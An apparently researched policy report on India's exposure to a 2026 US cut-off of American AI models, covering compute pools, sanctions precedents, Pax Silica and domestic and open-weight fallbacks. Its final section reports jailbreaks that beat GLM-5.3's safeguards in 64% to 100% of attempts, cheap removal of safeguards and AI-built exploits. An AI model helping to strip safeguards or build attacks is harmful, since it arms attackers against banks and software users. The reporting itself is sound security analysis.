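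In October, a senior official told Business Standard that there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now". The government is likely to encourage suppliers to rent chips to customers worldwide at commercial prices. In the latest bidding round, for 10,000 more chips, it plans to buy five years of use in advance and pass it on to start-ups and researchers as they apply. That protects the suppliers, but taxpayers will bear the cost if the chips stay idle.

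### Who builds on American models

Low use of the pool does not mean that Indians use little AI. A company that sends requests to Claude does not need to rent chips, because Anthropic has already rented them. Rhodium attributes the idle chips to weak domestic demand for AI, but some of the demand may have gone to American models.

India is one of the largest markets for Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft and has more than 650 million smartphone users, according to Bloomberg Tax's *India Moves to Lure Data Centers Despite Land, Energy Challenges* (2026). Google can therefore offer Gemini to many people who already use its other products. But the number of people using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini is a poor measure of dependence, because a student can switch chatbots within minutes while a bank may need weeks to test a new model.

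Large IT-services companies such as Infosys are more exposed than the student. They build and run software for businesses around the world, and Rhodium describes them as a way for American AI to reach those businesses. Indian companies have partnerships with major US technology companies and can cheaply supply engineers who work with a customer's staff to fit a model into the customer's systems.

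This business depends on Indian engineers being allowed to use the models. Suppose the Ohio insurer from the earlier example hires an Indian company to maintain its claims software, which runs on Fable 5. If Anthropic had restored the model only for Americans in June 2026, the insurer could have used it again, but the engineers in Bengaluru could not have tested or repaired the parts of the software that rely on it. The insurer might then have given the work to an American company. An order limiting access to Americans could therefore cost India export income even if nobody in India used the finished product.

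Many start-ups instead fine-tune an open-weight model, training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as medical records or questions from bank customers. Another executive told Singh that building a large model from scratch was impractical for many start-ups because it needed so much compute and good data. Start-ups that adapt a downloaded model are safer from a sudden cut-off than those that use an American API.

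The consultant estimated that more than 60% of start-ups seeking chips wanted them for inference, or running finished models. Training still took about 80% of the hours used, because a few companies that train large models need many chips for a long time.

### India's place in US plans to export AI

Rhodium argues that the data-centre boom makes India central to the US strategy for exporting AI. US companies need more computing power than they can build at home, and India is building more than its own companies can use. Indian IT companies could also sell American AI in countries where US companies have few staff. The US government wants to win those markets before China can offer a complete package of chips, models and services.

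This gives India some bargaining power. Rhodium expects the Indian government to demand reliable access to frontier models, stable tariffs and a role in manufacturing. Microsoft and Google would lose money if Washington cut off a country where they had spent billions, so they would have a reason to lobby against such an order. But lobbying takes time, and the June 2026 order took effect within hours. India also gave up some of its bargaining power when it promised the tax holiday until 2047, because withdrawing it would frighten other investors.

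Rhodium also claims that India cannot remain neutral between the United States and China while it hosts foreign computers, uses foreign models and sells services to foreign companies. India has less room to manoeuvre than its government suggests, but it can still use technology from both countries. Rhodium notes that Chinese models appeal to Indian developers who have struggled to build frontier models from scratch. Takshashila points out that India can use open Chinese models without buying Chinese hardware, and recommends a mix of American, Chinese and Indian models.

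Chinese developers could also rent India's idle chips, and Rhodium expected them to be keen to as long as US rules on remote access had gaps. Three weeks after Rhodium's study came out, BIS restricted large rentals of this kind. An Indian supplier that follows its government's advice to sell abroad must now check whether its customers are Chinese, or it may have trouble buying more chips.

The arrangement could also lose support within India. States have offered cheap land and power hoping for jobs, but Rhodium doubts that data centres can create as many as their owners promised. ICICI Securities expects the industry's water use to more than double by 2030. People living near a data centre may object to sharing water and electricity with it if most of its customers are abroad.

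### The debate between Nilekani and Raghavan

Before the June cut-off, Indian technology leaders disagreed about whether the country needed its own models. Nandan Nilekani, a co-founder of Infosys, wanted India to become the "use-case capital" of AI by applying it widely in fields such as farming, health and education. Vivek Raghavan, a co-founder of Sarvam AI, warned that reliance on foreign AI could lead to "technological colonisation". Business Today's *Why India's dependence on foreign AI is raising sovereignty concerns* (2026) concluded three days after the order that it had made Raghavan's warning more credible.

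In August Nilekani still argued that "infrastructure eventually gets commoditised" and that the value then moves to applications, according to IANS's *India poised to lead next phase of AI revolution* (2026). On this view, chips and models will become cheap and interchangeable, so India should focus on products that people use. India has built digital public services for hundreds of millions of people, and he thinks it can use AI on the same scale.

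His argument assumes that somebody will always be willing and able to sell India a good model. He defended that assumption in October, saying that nobody could control or "bottle" this technology and that many companies would supply it, according to IANS's *India will lead in how AI is diffused, delivered* (2026). The June order supports him to some extent, because it covered only two models and customers could switch to others. But most frontier developers are American, so one government could restrict many of the competing suppliers at once. Buyers of a cheap, interchangeable product can also be vulnerable to a cut-off. European countries, for example, struggled to replace Russian natural gas in 2022.

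Raghavan also makes an economic argument. In November he compared India's position to colonial trade, when the country exported raw cotton and imported finished cloth. India now exports data and imports intelligence, he said, according to Business Today's *India’s ChatGPT obsession is no measure of AI success* (2026). This complaint would apply even if the United States never withheld a model, because foreign companies would still keep most of the profit from the models. The comparison is imperfect, since an Indian company that pays for Claude can earn more from its own product than it spends on the model.

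Raghavan assumes that access to foreign models is too uncertain or too costly to build an economy on. But his alternative also relies on the United States, because Sarvam trains on Nvidia chips. Sarvam is still safer in one respect than a company using an American API, which can suddenly lose access to its model. If the US government stopped chip exports, Sarvam could keep running its existing models on chips already in India, probably for years.

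Both men also have a commercial interest in the answer. Infosys earns money fitting AI into other companies' systems, and Sarvam would benefit if the government and Indian businesses preferred Indian models. The two men agree on much of what Indians need, including AI that works by voice and in Indian languages. Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026) reports that Raghavan stressed both in November, and Nilekani had called them India's biggest opportunity in August.

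Neither approach is safer against every US decision. If the US government restricted all American frontier models, a country with its own models and engineers would recover sooner than one that had built only applications. If it restricted chips but left the models available, Nilekani's application companies could carry on, while Sarvam would have to wait for hardware to train its next model.

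## India's response to the June 2026 cut-off

In July 2025, eleven months before the Fable 5 order, Microsoft suspended its services to the Indian oil refiner Nayara Energy because the European Union had imposed sanctions on the company. The suspension showed how quickly a foreign supplier can stop a service in India, and a related case against another supplier showed what an Indian court can do about it.

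### The Nayara Energy case

The Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49.13% of Nayara. On 18 July 2025, the EU imposed sanctions on Nayara's refinery at Vadinar in western India as part of wider measures against Russia. Nayara owned about 8% of India's refining capacity and 7% of its fuel stations, according to S&P Global.

Microsoft then cut off Nayara's email, Teams messaging and cloud services. Nayara complained that it could not reach its own data even though it had paid for its licences in full. It asked the Delhi High Court for an urgent order, and on 28 July the court called on Microsoft to respond. Microsoft restored the services at 10am on 30 July, before the hearing, according to Rediff (2025).

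Thyagarajan (2025) reported in *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored* that the court had let Nayara withdraw its petition, with permission to return if the problem recurred. The court therefore never decided whether Microsoft had been entitled to suspend the services, although Nayara announced that the case had ended in its favour.

The refinery cut its output that month, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributed the cut to a lack of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts, so the case doesn't show that losing office software can stop a refinery.

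Nayara's dispute with the German software company SAP lasted much longer. SAP's Indian subsidiary also suspended its support in July 2025, including maintenance, expert help and the keys developers need to modify SAP's code. Nayara said it could not install updates for changes to India's sales tax. On 21 September 2026, the Delhi High Court ordered SAP India to resume support immediately, according to Business Standard's *SAP must restore Nayara Energy services* (2026). The order was interim, so the court's final decision could still differ.

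SAP had argued that its German parent could face criminal charges under the EU sanctions. The judge replied that the contract gave Indian law priority over foreign rules, and that SAP India was a separate company that could provide the support.

| | Microsoft and Nayara | SAP and Nayara | Anthropic and Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose rules led to the suspension | The EU's | The EU's | The United States' |
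| Who lost the service | One company | One company | All customers worldwide |
| How long it lasted | Days | About 14 months until the court order | 18 days |
| What happened next | Microsoft restored service two days after the court called on it to respond | An Indian court ordered SAP India to resume support | The US government withdrew its order |

In all three cases, the supplier obeyed a government that had no authority over the Indian customer, and paying the bills did not protect the customer. Nayara could read the EU's published sanctions and see why it was a target, but Indian users of Fable 5 had no access to the text of the order and had done nothing to prompt it.

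An Indian court would also have had much less power over Fable 5 than over SAP's software. SAP India had staff who could answer Nayara's questions and issue its keys, but an Indian subsidiary of Anthropic could not run Fable 5 if its American parent held the weights and refused to supply them. The court could perhaps have awarded damages, but Anthropic would probably have paid them rather than risk the criminal penalties Lutnick had threatened.

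The Hindustan Times opinion article *Starlink and the digital sovereignty question* (2026) argues that dependence becomes a sovereignty problem when an outsider can interrupt an essential service and India cannot restore it before serious harm follows. By this test, the loss of Fable 5 was fairly mild, because most users could switch to another model. It would have been more serious if a hospital had relied on Fable 5 to sort emergency patients and had no tested replacement.

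### The assurances India sought

The first Indian reactions to the June order were mostly calls for self-reliance. Tejasvi Surya, a member of parliament from Bengaluru who leads the ruling party's youth wing, said there was "simply no alternative to building sovereign AI capability", according to Prokerala's *US AI curbs show need for India's sovereign AI* (2026). In *Someone Else Owns India's Off Switch*, Guttula (2026) called for an Indian-controlled cloud and Indian versions of the systems that look up internet addresses and verify websites. These measures might keep Indian websites working in a crisis, but they would not restore access to an American model.

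Indian officials also sought more reliable access to American models. S. Krishnan of the IT ministry raised the matter at a summit in Washington on 25 June, when Fable 5 had been unavailable for 13 days. India wanted to use models such as Claude in public services, and he said "we can't have abrupt cutoffs", according to NewKerala's *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026).

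Krishnan described the American reply in two ways. He told Seth (*US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’*, 2026) that US officials had mentioned that access "once it is provided, will not be cut off", and added, "I think that was an assurance." He told the news agency ANI that the United States would ensure that "for trusted partners, access will not be an issue". The first description covers only access that India already has, while the second could include new models, but only if the United States counts India as a trusted partner. Krishnan did not explain who decides that.

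Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, was more cautious. He said the United States intended to continue a "gradual measured approach" to releasing Anthropic's models, to keep the releases safe for both countries and other trusted partners. He mentioned critical infrastructure and the power grid, but said the details were too sensitive to discuss publicly, according to NewKerala's *US-India AI Technology Approvals and Security Talks* (2026).

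Helberg's approach is compatible with the assurance that Krishnan described, because the United States can delay a new model's release in India without breaking a promise not to cut off access. For example, if American banks got a new model in March and Indian banks got it in June, the Indian banks would wait three months longer but keep access to the models they already had.

It is also unclear whether the assurance would bind the Commerce Department, which restricted Fable 5, because Helberg works for the State Department. When Lutnick withdrew the restriction five days after the summit, he kept the right to reimpose it and made no public exception for India.

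By early December 2026, neither government had published a written guarantee of access to American models. A confidential guarantee may exist, but an Indian company could not rely on one it had not seen.

### Pax Silica

The summit was a meeting of Pax Silica, a US-led group of countries that want secure supplies for AI, including minerals, chips and energy. The group began in December 2025 without India, which joined in February 2026, on the last day of its AI Impact Summit. Bhandari wrote in *India Signs the Pax Silica* (2026) that few had expected India to sign so soon. Helberg said at the time that the members were saying no to "weaponised dependency" (*As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency*, Lokmat Times, 2026).

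The group's founding declaration is the closest thing India has to a written promise of access. NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* reproduces the text, in which members promise to "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" across the full range of AI technology. The promise is weak because it commits members only to try, and the June order made no exception for India, which had signed the declaration almost four months earlier.

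On 15 November, India and nine other members signed a further agreement, the San Francisco Declaration. It commits them to work together to protect sensitive technologies and the infrastructure AI depends on, according to The Hitavada's *India, 9 nations sign deal for super intelligence supply chains* (2026). Makhana Mornings' *India’s new AI supply-chain declaration reaches beyond the chip* (2026) notes that the declaration doesn't grant automatic access to controlled technology or award India any contracts.

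Singapore also signed Pax Silica, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India Joins US-Led Pact on AI Supply Chains* (2026). The next day, BIS named Singapore as one of the five countries that need licences for advanced American chips, so membership does not prevent the United States from restricting a partner.

In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean considers Pax Silica the best available forum of its kind but reports criticism that it is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States. He found few tangible results by the summer, among them a training programme with Stanford University and PaxPass, a system for checking and tracking AI-related cargo. The United States committed $50 million to PaxPass, according to NewKerala's *US-India AI Partnership* (2026).

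PaxPass will start in Panama and may later include India. It could speed up deliveries to Indian data centres, but Bean points out that the same tracking could help enforce export controls. India would then help the United States track chips without gaining any say over who may buy them.

Pax Silica could still help India by giving its officials regular contact with the Americans who shape these policies. The San Francisco signatories plan to set up working groups, and India could use one to negotiate advance notice of restrictions. The United States might promise notice more readily than permanent access, because it could still restrict access if it found a real danger.

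### The plan for domestic infrastructure

Within three days of the June order, the Indian government had begun planning AI infrastructure under domestic control, according to Kumar's *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development*, which cites the *Economic Times*. The government asked NITI Aayog, its policy think tank, to find the gaps in India's AI strategy and recommend how to fill them. The government could then expand the IndiaAI Mission or start a new programme.

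One aim is to build more data centres so that AI processing stays in India. This would help in another cut-off only if Indian organisations controlled the chips and had models to run on them. Most of the chips in the IndiaAI pool were idle in early 2026, so adding more is not the most urgent need. The government could reserve some of the idle chips for emergencies and keep a tested model ready on them. That would cost much less than a new data centre and could be done sooner.

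### Models built in India

Sarvam AI has released or announced several models. The table lists its main language models.

| Model | Parameters | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Multilingual models, July 2026 | 7 billion and 70 billion | Trained on 2 trillion tokens; support more than ten Indian languages |
| Sarvam-105B-1711, November 2026 | 105 billion | Open-weight; costs Rs 25 (about $0.26) per million tokens of output |
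| Planned model, announced in July 2026 | More than 1 trillion | Sarvam intends to train it from scratch in India and charge about a fifth of what global rivals do |

Sarvam offers the July models through a platform for banks, government bodies and start-ups that want to adapt a model to their own needs, according to NewKerala's *Sarvam AI Launches Platform for India-Centric AI Models* (2026). In November, it released a small model for making quick decisions in business software. The model responds in 44 milliseconds, and companies can run it on their own computers, according to webindia123's *Sarvam launches AI decision model with 44-millisecond response time* (2026). BharatGen, a publicly funded group led by the engineering university IIT Bombay, had already released a 17-billion-parameter model in February 2026.

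These models are well behind the frontier. Kanchwala reports in *India’s Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model* that Sarvam-105B-1711 performs about as well on benchmarks as Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model from an older generation than Google's current Gemini 4 models. A model at this level can answer many routine customer questions, but it would be a poor replacement for Fable 5 in a long programming task, where one early mistake can spoil hours of later work.

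One successful training run of the 70-billion-parameter model could have cost about Rs 9 crore, or a little under $1 million, in computing. Training on 2 trillion tokens would have needed about 6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion = 8.4 × 10^23 operations. Sarvam's reported allocation of 4,096 H100s, at 40% of their peak speed, could complete that in about six days. The estimate uses the IndiaAI pool's lowest unsubsidised price of Rs 153 per chip per hour. It leaves out salaries, data and failed experiments, which can easily cost more than the run itself.

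Sarvam may be able to train even its planned trillion-parameter model on the same chips. Most models of that size use only a small share of their parameters for each token. If Sarvam's used 40 billion and learned from 20 trillion tokens, training would take about five weeks. But the model would not necessarily perform well just because it was large. Frontier developers also run many experiments before the main training run and spend heavily on further training afterwards. In December 2025, Anthropic was using about 290 times as much compute as Sarvam's allocation.

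Sarvam also wants to control how customers use its models. Kanchwala reported in *Sarvam Bets Big On India's AI Future With Trillion-Parameter Model* that Sarvam was launching a platform to run models on servers in India. In *Sarvam has India's AI edge, but can it survive Big Tech's shadow?*, Dhruvaraj (2026) describes this local service as part of what Sarvam sells, which makes sense for a company whose models cannot yet outperform American ones.

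By November, Sarvam was also offering Chinese models, according to *Sarvam AI Offers Chinese Models* (Bordoloi, 2026). This suggests that its own models don't meet all its customers' needs. Bordoloi is nevertheless optimistic about India's position. If Sarvam runs downloaded copies of the Chinese models on chips it controls, its customers are partly protected from an American cut-off, although they still depend on foreign developers for better versions.

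### Bernstein's case for an Indian foundation model

Ten days after the June order, the brokerage Bernstein urged India to build its own foundation models, the large general models that others adapt for particular uses. It warned that Indian companies might otherwise have to use models "one or two generations" behind those available in the United States and China, according to NewKerala's *India Urged to Build Indigenous AI Models to Avoid Dependence* (2026). A start-up in Bengaluru would then struggle to compete with an equally skilled one in San Francisco.

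Bernstein compared advanced AI to fighter jets, which governments sell only to countries they trust. It also argued that India risked losing control of an essential technology if it built only applications.

Bernstein is an investment firm that advises stock investors. It may understand how dependence could hurt Indian companies' profits, but it has no special authority on national security or training frontier models. Its clients could also gain or lose money if the government followed its advice.

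The main weakness in its argument is that Indian models are behind too. A company that switched from Fable 5 to Sarvam-105B-1711 today would be choosing the disadvantage Bernstein warns about, whereas customers who lost Fable 5 in June could go back to Opus 4.8. An Indian model becomes valuable if foreign suppliers withhold several generations of models, or if it does something well that theirs do badly.

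Bernstein's more specific suggestion, that India use its own data to build specialised models for health care, industry and defence, is easier to justify. A model that reads Indian medical records well could be useful even if no foreign government ever cut off access. India might also not want to send defence data to an American company, however reliable the service.

### Three strategies against a repeat of June

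India could try to obtain guaranteed access to American models, use several suppliers, or build its own models. The table shows what would still work in India the next morning if the US government issued another order late on a Friday and gave the developer 90 minutes to comply.

| Strategy | The order covers one developer's two newest models | The order covers all American frontier models |
|---|---|---|
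| Guaranteed access | The restricted models would work only if the developer could already identify exempt Indian users | The same |
| Several suppliers | Older models from the same developer and models from its competitors would work | Only models from other countries would work |
| Domestic models | Indian models would work, but few customers would need them | Indian models would work, with lower quality and limited capacity |

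A guarantee of access would probably have failed on the first night of the June cut-off, because Anthropic could not check its users' nationality. Indians with a legal exemption would have lost Fable 5 just as Americans did. For a guarantee to work immediately, the two governments would have to agree in advance on a list of Indian organisations, Anthropic would have to verify their accounts, and the US government would have to exempt those organisations from future orders.

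Such a list could help most with models like Mythos 5, which Lutnick released to approved organisations after two weeks. India's power companies and banks could use early access to find flaws in their systems. The Bengaluru firm from the earlier example would benefit less, because a list of critical organisations would probably not include a small company that sells customer-service software.

Using several suppliers would have worked well in June. The Bengaluru firm could have switched from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 under the same contract, or to a model from OpenAI or Google. It would have lost any abilities that only Fable 5 had, and it might have spent the weekend correcting instructions that worked badly with the replacement. To avoid those last-minute corrections, it could run its test questions on a second model every month and send that model a small share of real requests.

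Domestic models offer the most protection against an order that covers all American frontier models. The Bengaluru firm could run Sarvam-105B-1711 itself or pay Sarvam to do so. If the firm's banks sent a million questions a day and each answer took 300 tokens, the output would cost about Rs 7,500 ($77) a day at Sarvam's price. Processing the questions would cost extra, but the total would still be modest. Capacity would be a harder problem than price, because thousands of other companies might want the same service that morning and Sarvam might not have enough chips ready.

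Much of India's software industry would still be in trouble, because engineers who maintain software for clients abroad would need an exemption to use the American models that the software runs on.

Most companies should start by using several suppliers, which is cheap and also protects against ordinary outages. The government should make sure that hospitals, banks and public services have a model that can run entirely on chips in India, whether an Indian or a foreign company trained it. India should still negotiate with Washington, especially over access to new models, but it should not count on negotiations to keep a service running overnight.

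### What India can do about safety

India announced an AI Safety Institute in January 2025. It works through a network of universities and other partners, whose projects include detecting deepfakes and reducing bias. The institute does not appear to have published how many full-time staff it has. Its network probably gives it a good range of expertise, but testing a frontier model quickly before release needs a dedicated team like the one at Britain's AISI.

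There is no public sign that the Indian institute has tested an American frontier model before its release. It has no legal right to demand access, and the IT ministry's AI governance guidelines, published in November 2025, did not create one. The guidelines recommended relying mainly on existing laws and voluntary measures rather than a separate AI law. The ministry wanted to avoid slowing innovation, but its approach leaves the institute dependent on what developers choose to share.

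India has since made a political commitment in the same direction by signing an AI declaration at the June summit, along with 34 other countries, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India Among 35 Nations In US-Led Push For Trusted Ai Supply Chains* (2026). The signatories favoured pro-growth policies over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). India would now find it awkward to propose a compulsory test for foreign models, although it could still ask for voluntary access.

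Even without special access, the institute could use an ordinary API account to test whether a model's safeguards work as well in Indian languages as in English. If a model answered 2% of a set of dangerous requests in English and 10% of the same requests in Tamil, a user could get five times as many harmful answers by switching to Tamil. American developers have a large market in India and would want to know about such a flaw, so the institute could offer to run these tests in return for access to models before their release.

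India has much more influence over its own developers. The government pays part of Sarvam's computing bill, so it could require safety tests as a condition of the subsidy and publish the results. Testing is especially important for open-weight models, which Sarvam cannot recall after release.

The institute could also prepare for the next cut-off by testing the models companies are likely to switch to. A bank that changes models overnight has little time to check whether the new one will reveal a customer's account details to someone else. If the institute had already tested the main alternatives in several Indian languages, the bank could at least rule out the worst ones.

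## Open-weight models as a fallback

A company that loses access to an American model can download an open-weight one and run it on chips it owns or rents. In early December 2026, the strongest open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Moonshot put the model's weights on Hugging Face in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The strongest American open-weight model was Ergo, whose weights Amazon published on 1 December.

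Either Ergo or K3.1 Pro would now be a fair replacement for Claude Fable 5 as it stood in June. Raschka (2026) found in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Ergo scores about as well as Fable 5 on a broad index of AI ability, and that K3.1 Pro scores higher.

Customers had worse open-weight options when the June order arrived. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai), came out four days later and was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. CAISI (2026), the US Commerce Department's testing body, judged it similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025. A company that switched from Fable 5 to GLM-5.2 would have gone back about six months in capability.

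### How far behind open models are

Raschka used the testing firm Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. For each open model, he found the first publicly available closed model to match or beat its score. K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before his comparison on 3 December. Ergo scored 323, a level Fable 5 had reached 177 days before the comparison. The leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

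The lag depends on the date of the comparison. When Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, the model was 64 days behind. The lag then grows by a day each day until someone publishes a better open model. The gap at release has not shrunk steadily. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025, and Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, was 95 days behind in July 2026.

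Other measurements show longer lags. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its index of general ability. A May 2026 analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can prepare a model for public questions, which may also end up in its training data, so the private tests are probably a better guide to how models handle unfamiliar work. A company would learn more from testing models on its own questions, which are also private, than from any index.

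In cybersecurity, the best open model in October 2026 was six to seven months behind, according to Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch AI. That model was GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. Barry compared its score on a cyber index with the earlier scores of closed models. Britain's AI Security Institute had found a smaller gap of four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, down from six to ten through most of 2025, in UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

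The estimates may differ partly because AISI compared release dates, while Epoch AI counted back from October, when GLM-5.3 had already been out for several weeks. Either way, the gap would matter little to the Bengaluru firm from the earlier example, which answers bank customers' questions, but it would matter to a power company that had lost access to Mythos 5 and wanted another model to search its network for flaws.

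### The hardware for Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with much more training at the final stage, so the two models are the same size. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to NVIDIA. It uses only 104 billion of them for each token, which saves computation, but the chips still have to hold the whole model in memory because the next token may need different parameters.

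At 8 bits (one byte) per parameter, the weights take up 2,800 gigabytes (GB). An Nvidia H100 has 80 GB of memory, so 35 of them would hold the weights but leave no room for users' requests. Many companies compress weights to 4 bits, which halves the memory needed but can make answers slightly worse. The table assumes that the company rents whole servers of eight H100s. It uses Raschka's figure of 1.1 trillion parameters for Ergo.

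| Model and precision | Memory for weights | Chips for weights alone | Chips in whole servers | Memory left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro, 16 bits | 5,600 GB | 70 | 72 | 160 GB |
| K3.1 Pro, 8 bits | 2,800 GB | 35 | 40 | 400 GB |
| K3.1 Pro, 4 bits | 1,400 GB | 18 | 24 | 520 GB |
| Ergo, 8 bits | 1,100 GB | 14 | 16 | 180 GB |
| Ergo, 4 bits | 550 GB | 7 | 8 | 90 GB |

The leftover memory limits how many people can use the model at once, because the chips must store working data for every open conversation. Suppose the Bengaluru firm runs K3.1 Pro at 4 bits on 24 chips. If other software takes 100 GB and each conversation takes 2 GB, the firm can handle 210 conversations at a time.

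A million questions a day is about 12 a second. If each answer takes 15 seconds, about 175 conversations will be open on average, which fits in memory. In a busy hour, at three times the average rate, more than 500 would be open, and the firm would need at least one more server. The 2 GB figure is invented. Long documents would need more, and the chips might be too slow for that many answers even with enough memory.

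Twenty-four H100s would cost about Rs 88,000 ($910) a day at the IndiaAI pool's lowest unsubsidised price, even if nobody used them. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Moonshot's own API charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. A million 300-token answers a day would therefore cost $3,000, plus the input. Hosting the model could be cheaper for a busy service. The API would suit a company that needed the model only in emergencies, although Moonshot can cut off an API customer just as Anthropic can.

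Chip controls also affect the use of open-weight models. The Bengaluru firm could rent the 24 chips in India, but a Malaysian company that wanted to import them would need an American licence under the November rule. Newer chips would reduce the number of machines needed. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the older model's page on Dell's section of Hugging Face, lists a compatible server that uses Nvidia B300s, which have about 288 GB of memory each. One server with eight B300s could hold the 4-bit weights and leave about 900 GB for users. A company that could get only H100s would need three servers to run the same model.

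Ergo may be the more realistic choice for many companies because a 4-bit copy fits on one H100 server, though the remaining 90 GB of memory would support only a small service.

### What a developer can still withhold

Moonshot can't switch off a downloaded copy of K3.1 Pro, but the customer has to download it in time. At one gigabit per second, the 1,400 GB download takes about three hours, twice as long as the notice Anthropic received in June. Hugging Face is also an American company, so the US government could press it to remove a model, though copies already downloaded would keep working. Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

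Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 License* (2026) grants permission to use the model free of charge, but Moonshot has no general duty to fix the model's flaws, help users install it or publish a successor. Any successor may also come with stricter terms. Some newer Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement, according to a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China (2026).

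The committees also cited reports that Beijing had considered restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models. If Beijing did so and nobody else published a better open model, a company still using K3.1 Pro in December 2027 would be about 15 months behind the frontier (the present gap of 93 days plus another 365). Its product would still work, but a competitor with a newer model might offer a much better one.

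Other developers could improve K3.1 Pro with further training, but they could not reproduce Moonshot's work from scratch. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full recipe for its training data.

### Distillation and the independence of Chinese models

American officials say that Chinese models, which seem to offer independence from the United States, get much of their ability from American models. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (September 2026). The House committees said federal investigations had found that major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect American models' answers.

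Researchers at the security company Graphistry raised a similar suspicion about GLM-5.2, suggesting that it might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai did not respond to Axios' request for comment.

Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique during talks in July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026). The technique is common and not itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using it to build competing models. A US official told Reuters that Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with US models, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

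K3.1 Pro gives some support to the second view. Moonshot attributes its progress to much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and is rewarded when it succeeds. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. Copying GPT-6 Astra's answers would not easily produce that lead. But the result does not rule out distillation at an earlier stage or from another model, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored slightly higher than K3.1 Pro.

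If the US official is right, blocking Chinese developers' accounts would slow the next generation of open models, and companies abroad that relied on those models would fall further behind. Moonshot's hardware is another possible weak point, because the White House accused the company in July of using banned Nvidia chips. Neither problem would stop a company from running a copy of a model it already had.

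Distillation could also make a Chinese model worse at checking an American one, because a model trained on another's answers may learn the other model's mistakes. The Bengaluru firm should test for shared errors before using K3.1 Pro to review Claude's replies.

Ergo's American origin would reassure a US client that forbids Chinese models, but the US government could more easily persuade Amazon than a Chinese developer not to publish a successor. A company that wanted protection from decisions in both countries could keep copies of both Ergo and a Chinese model.

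### Removable safeguards and local testing

Nobody can monitor every copy of an open-weight model or stop users from removing its safeguards. The House committees estimated that removing GLM-5.3's safeguards costs a few thousand dollars in computing.

An attacker often would not need to bypass an open-weight model's safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks that the safety organisation SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Its developer, Z.ai, took more care with GLM-5.3. It delayed releasing the weights for two weeks to test the model and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

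That work did not achieve much, according to Anthropic researchers. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past the model's safeguards with simple techniques in 64% to 100% of attempts, depending on the test. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits from this comparison, but its finding is consistent with SaferAI's results for the earlier model.

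Attackers breached several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. Public reports cited by the House committees said the attackers used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 identified flaws in the Firefox browser from security fixes that had not yet reached users, then built working attacks on six versions for about $1,000 each.

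Defenders can also use open-weight models. After a run of serious vulnerability disclosures in October, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that the cyber risks of AI had started to materialise. His best guess was that software repair had also sped up.

For a company that uses an open model as a fallback, the more immediate problem is that it must take over the provider's work. As eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* points out, it has to control who can use the model, keep logs, watch for misuse and test the system. A large bank may already have staff for this, but a small software firm may not, and hiring them would be hard during a rushed switch in a cut-off.

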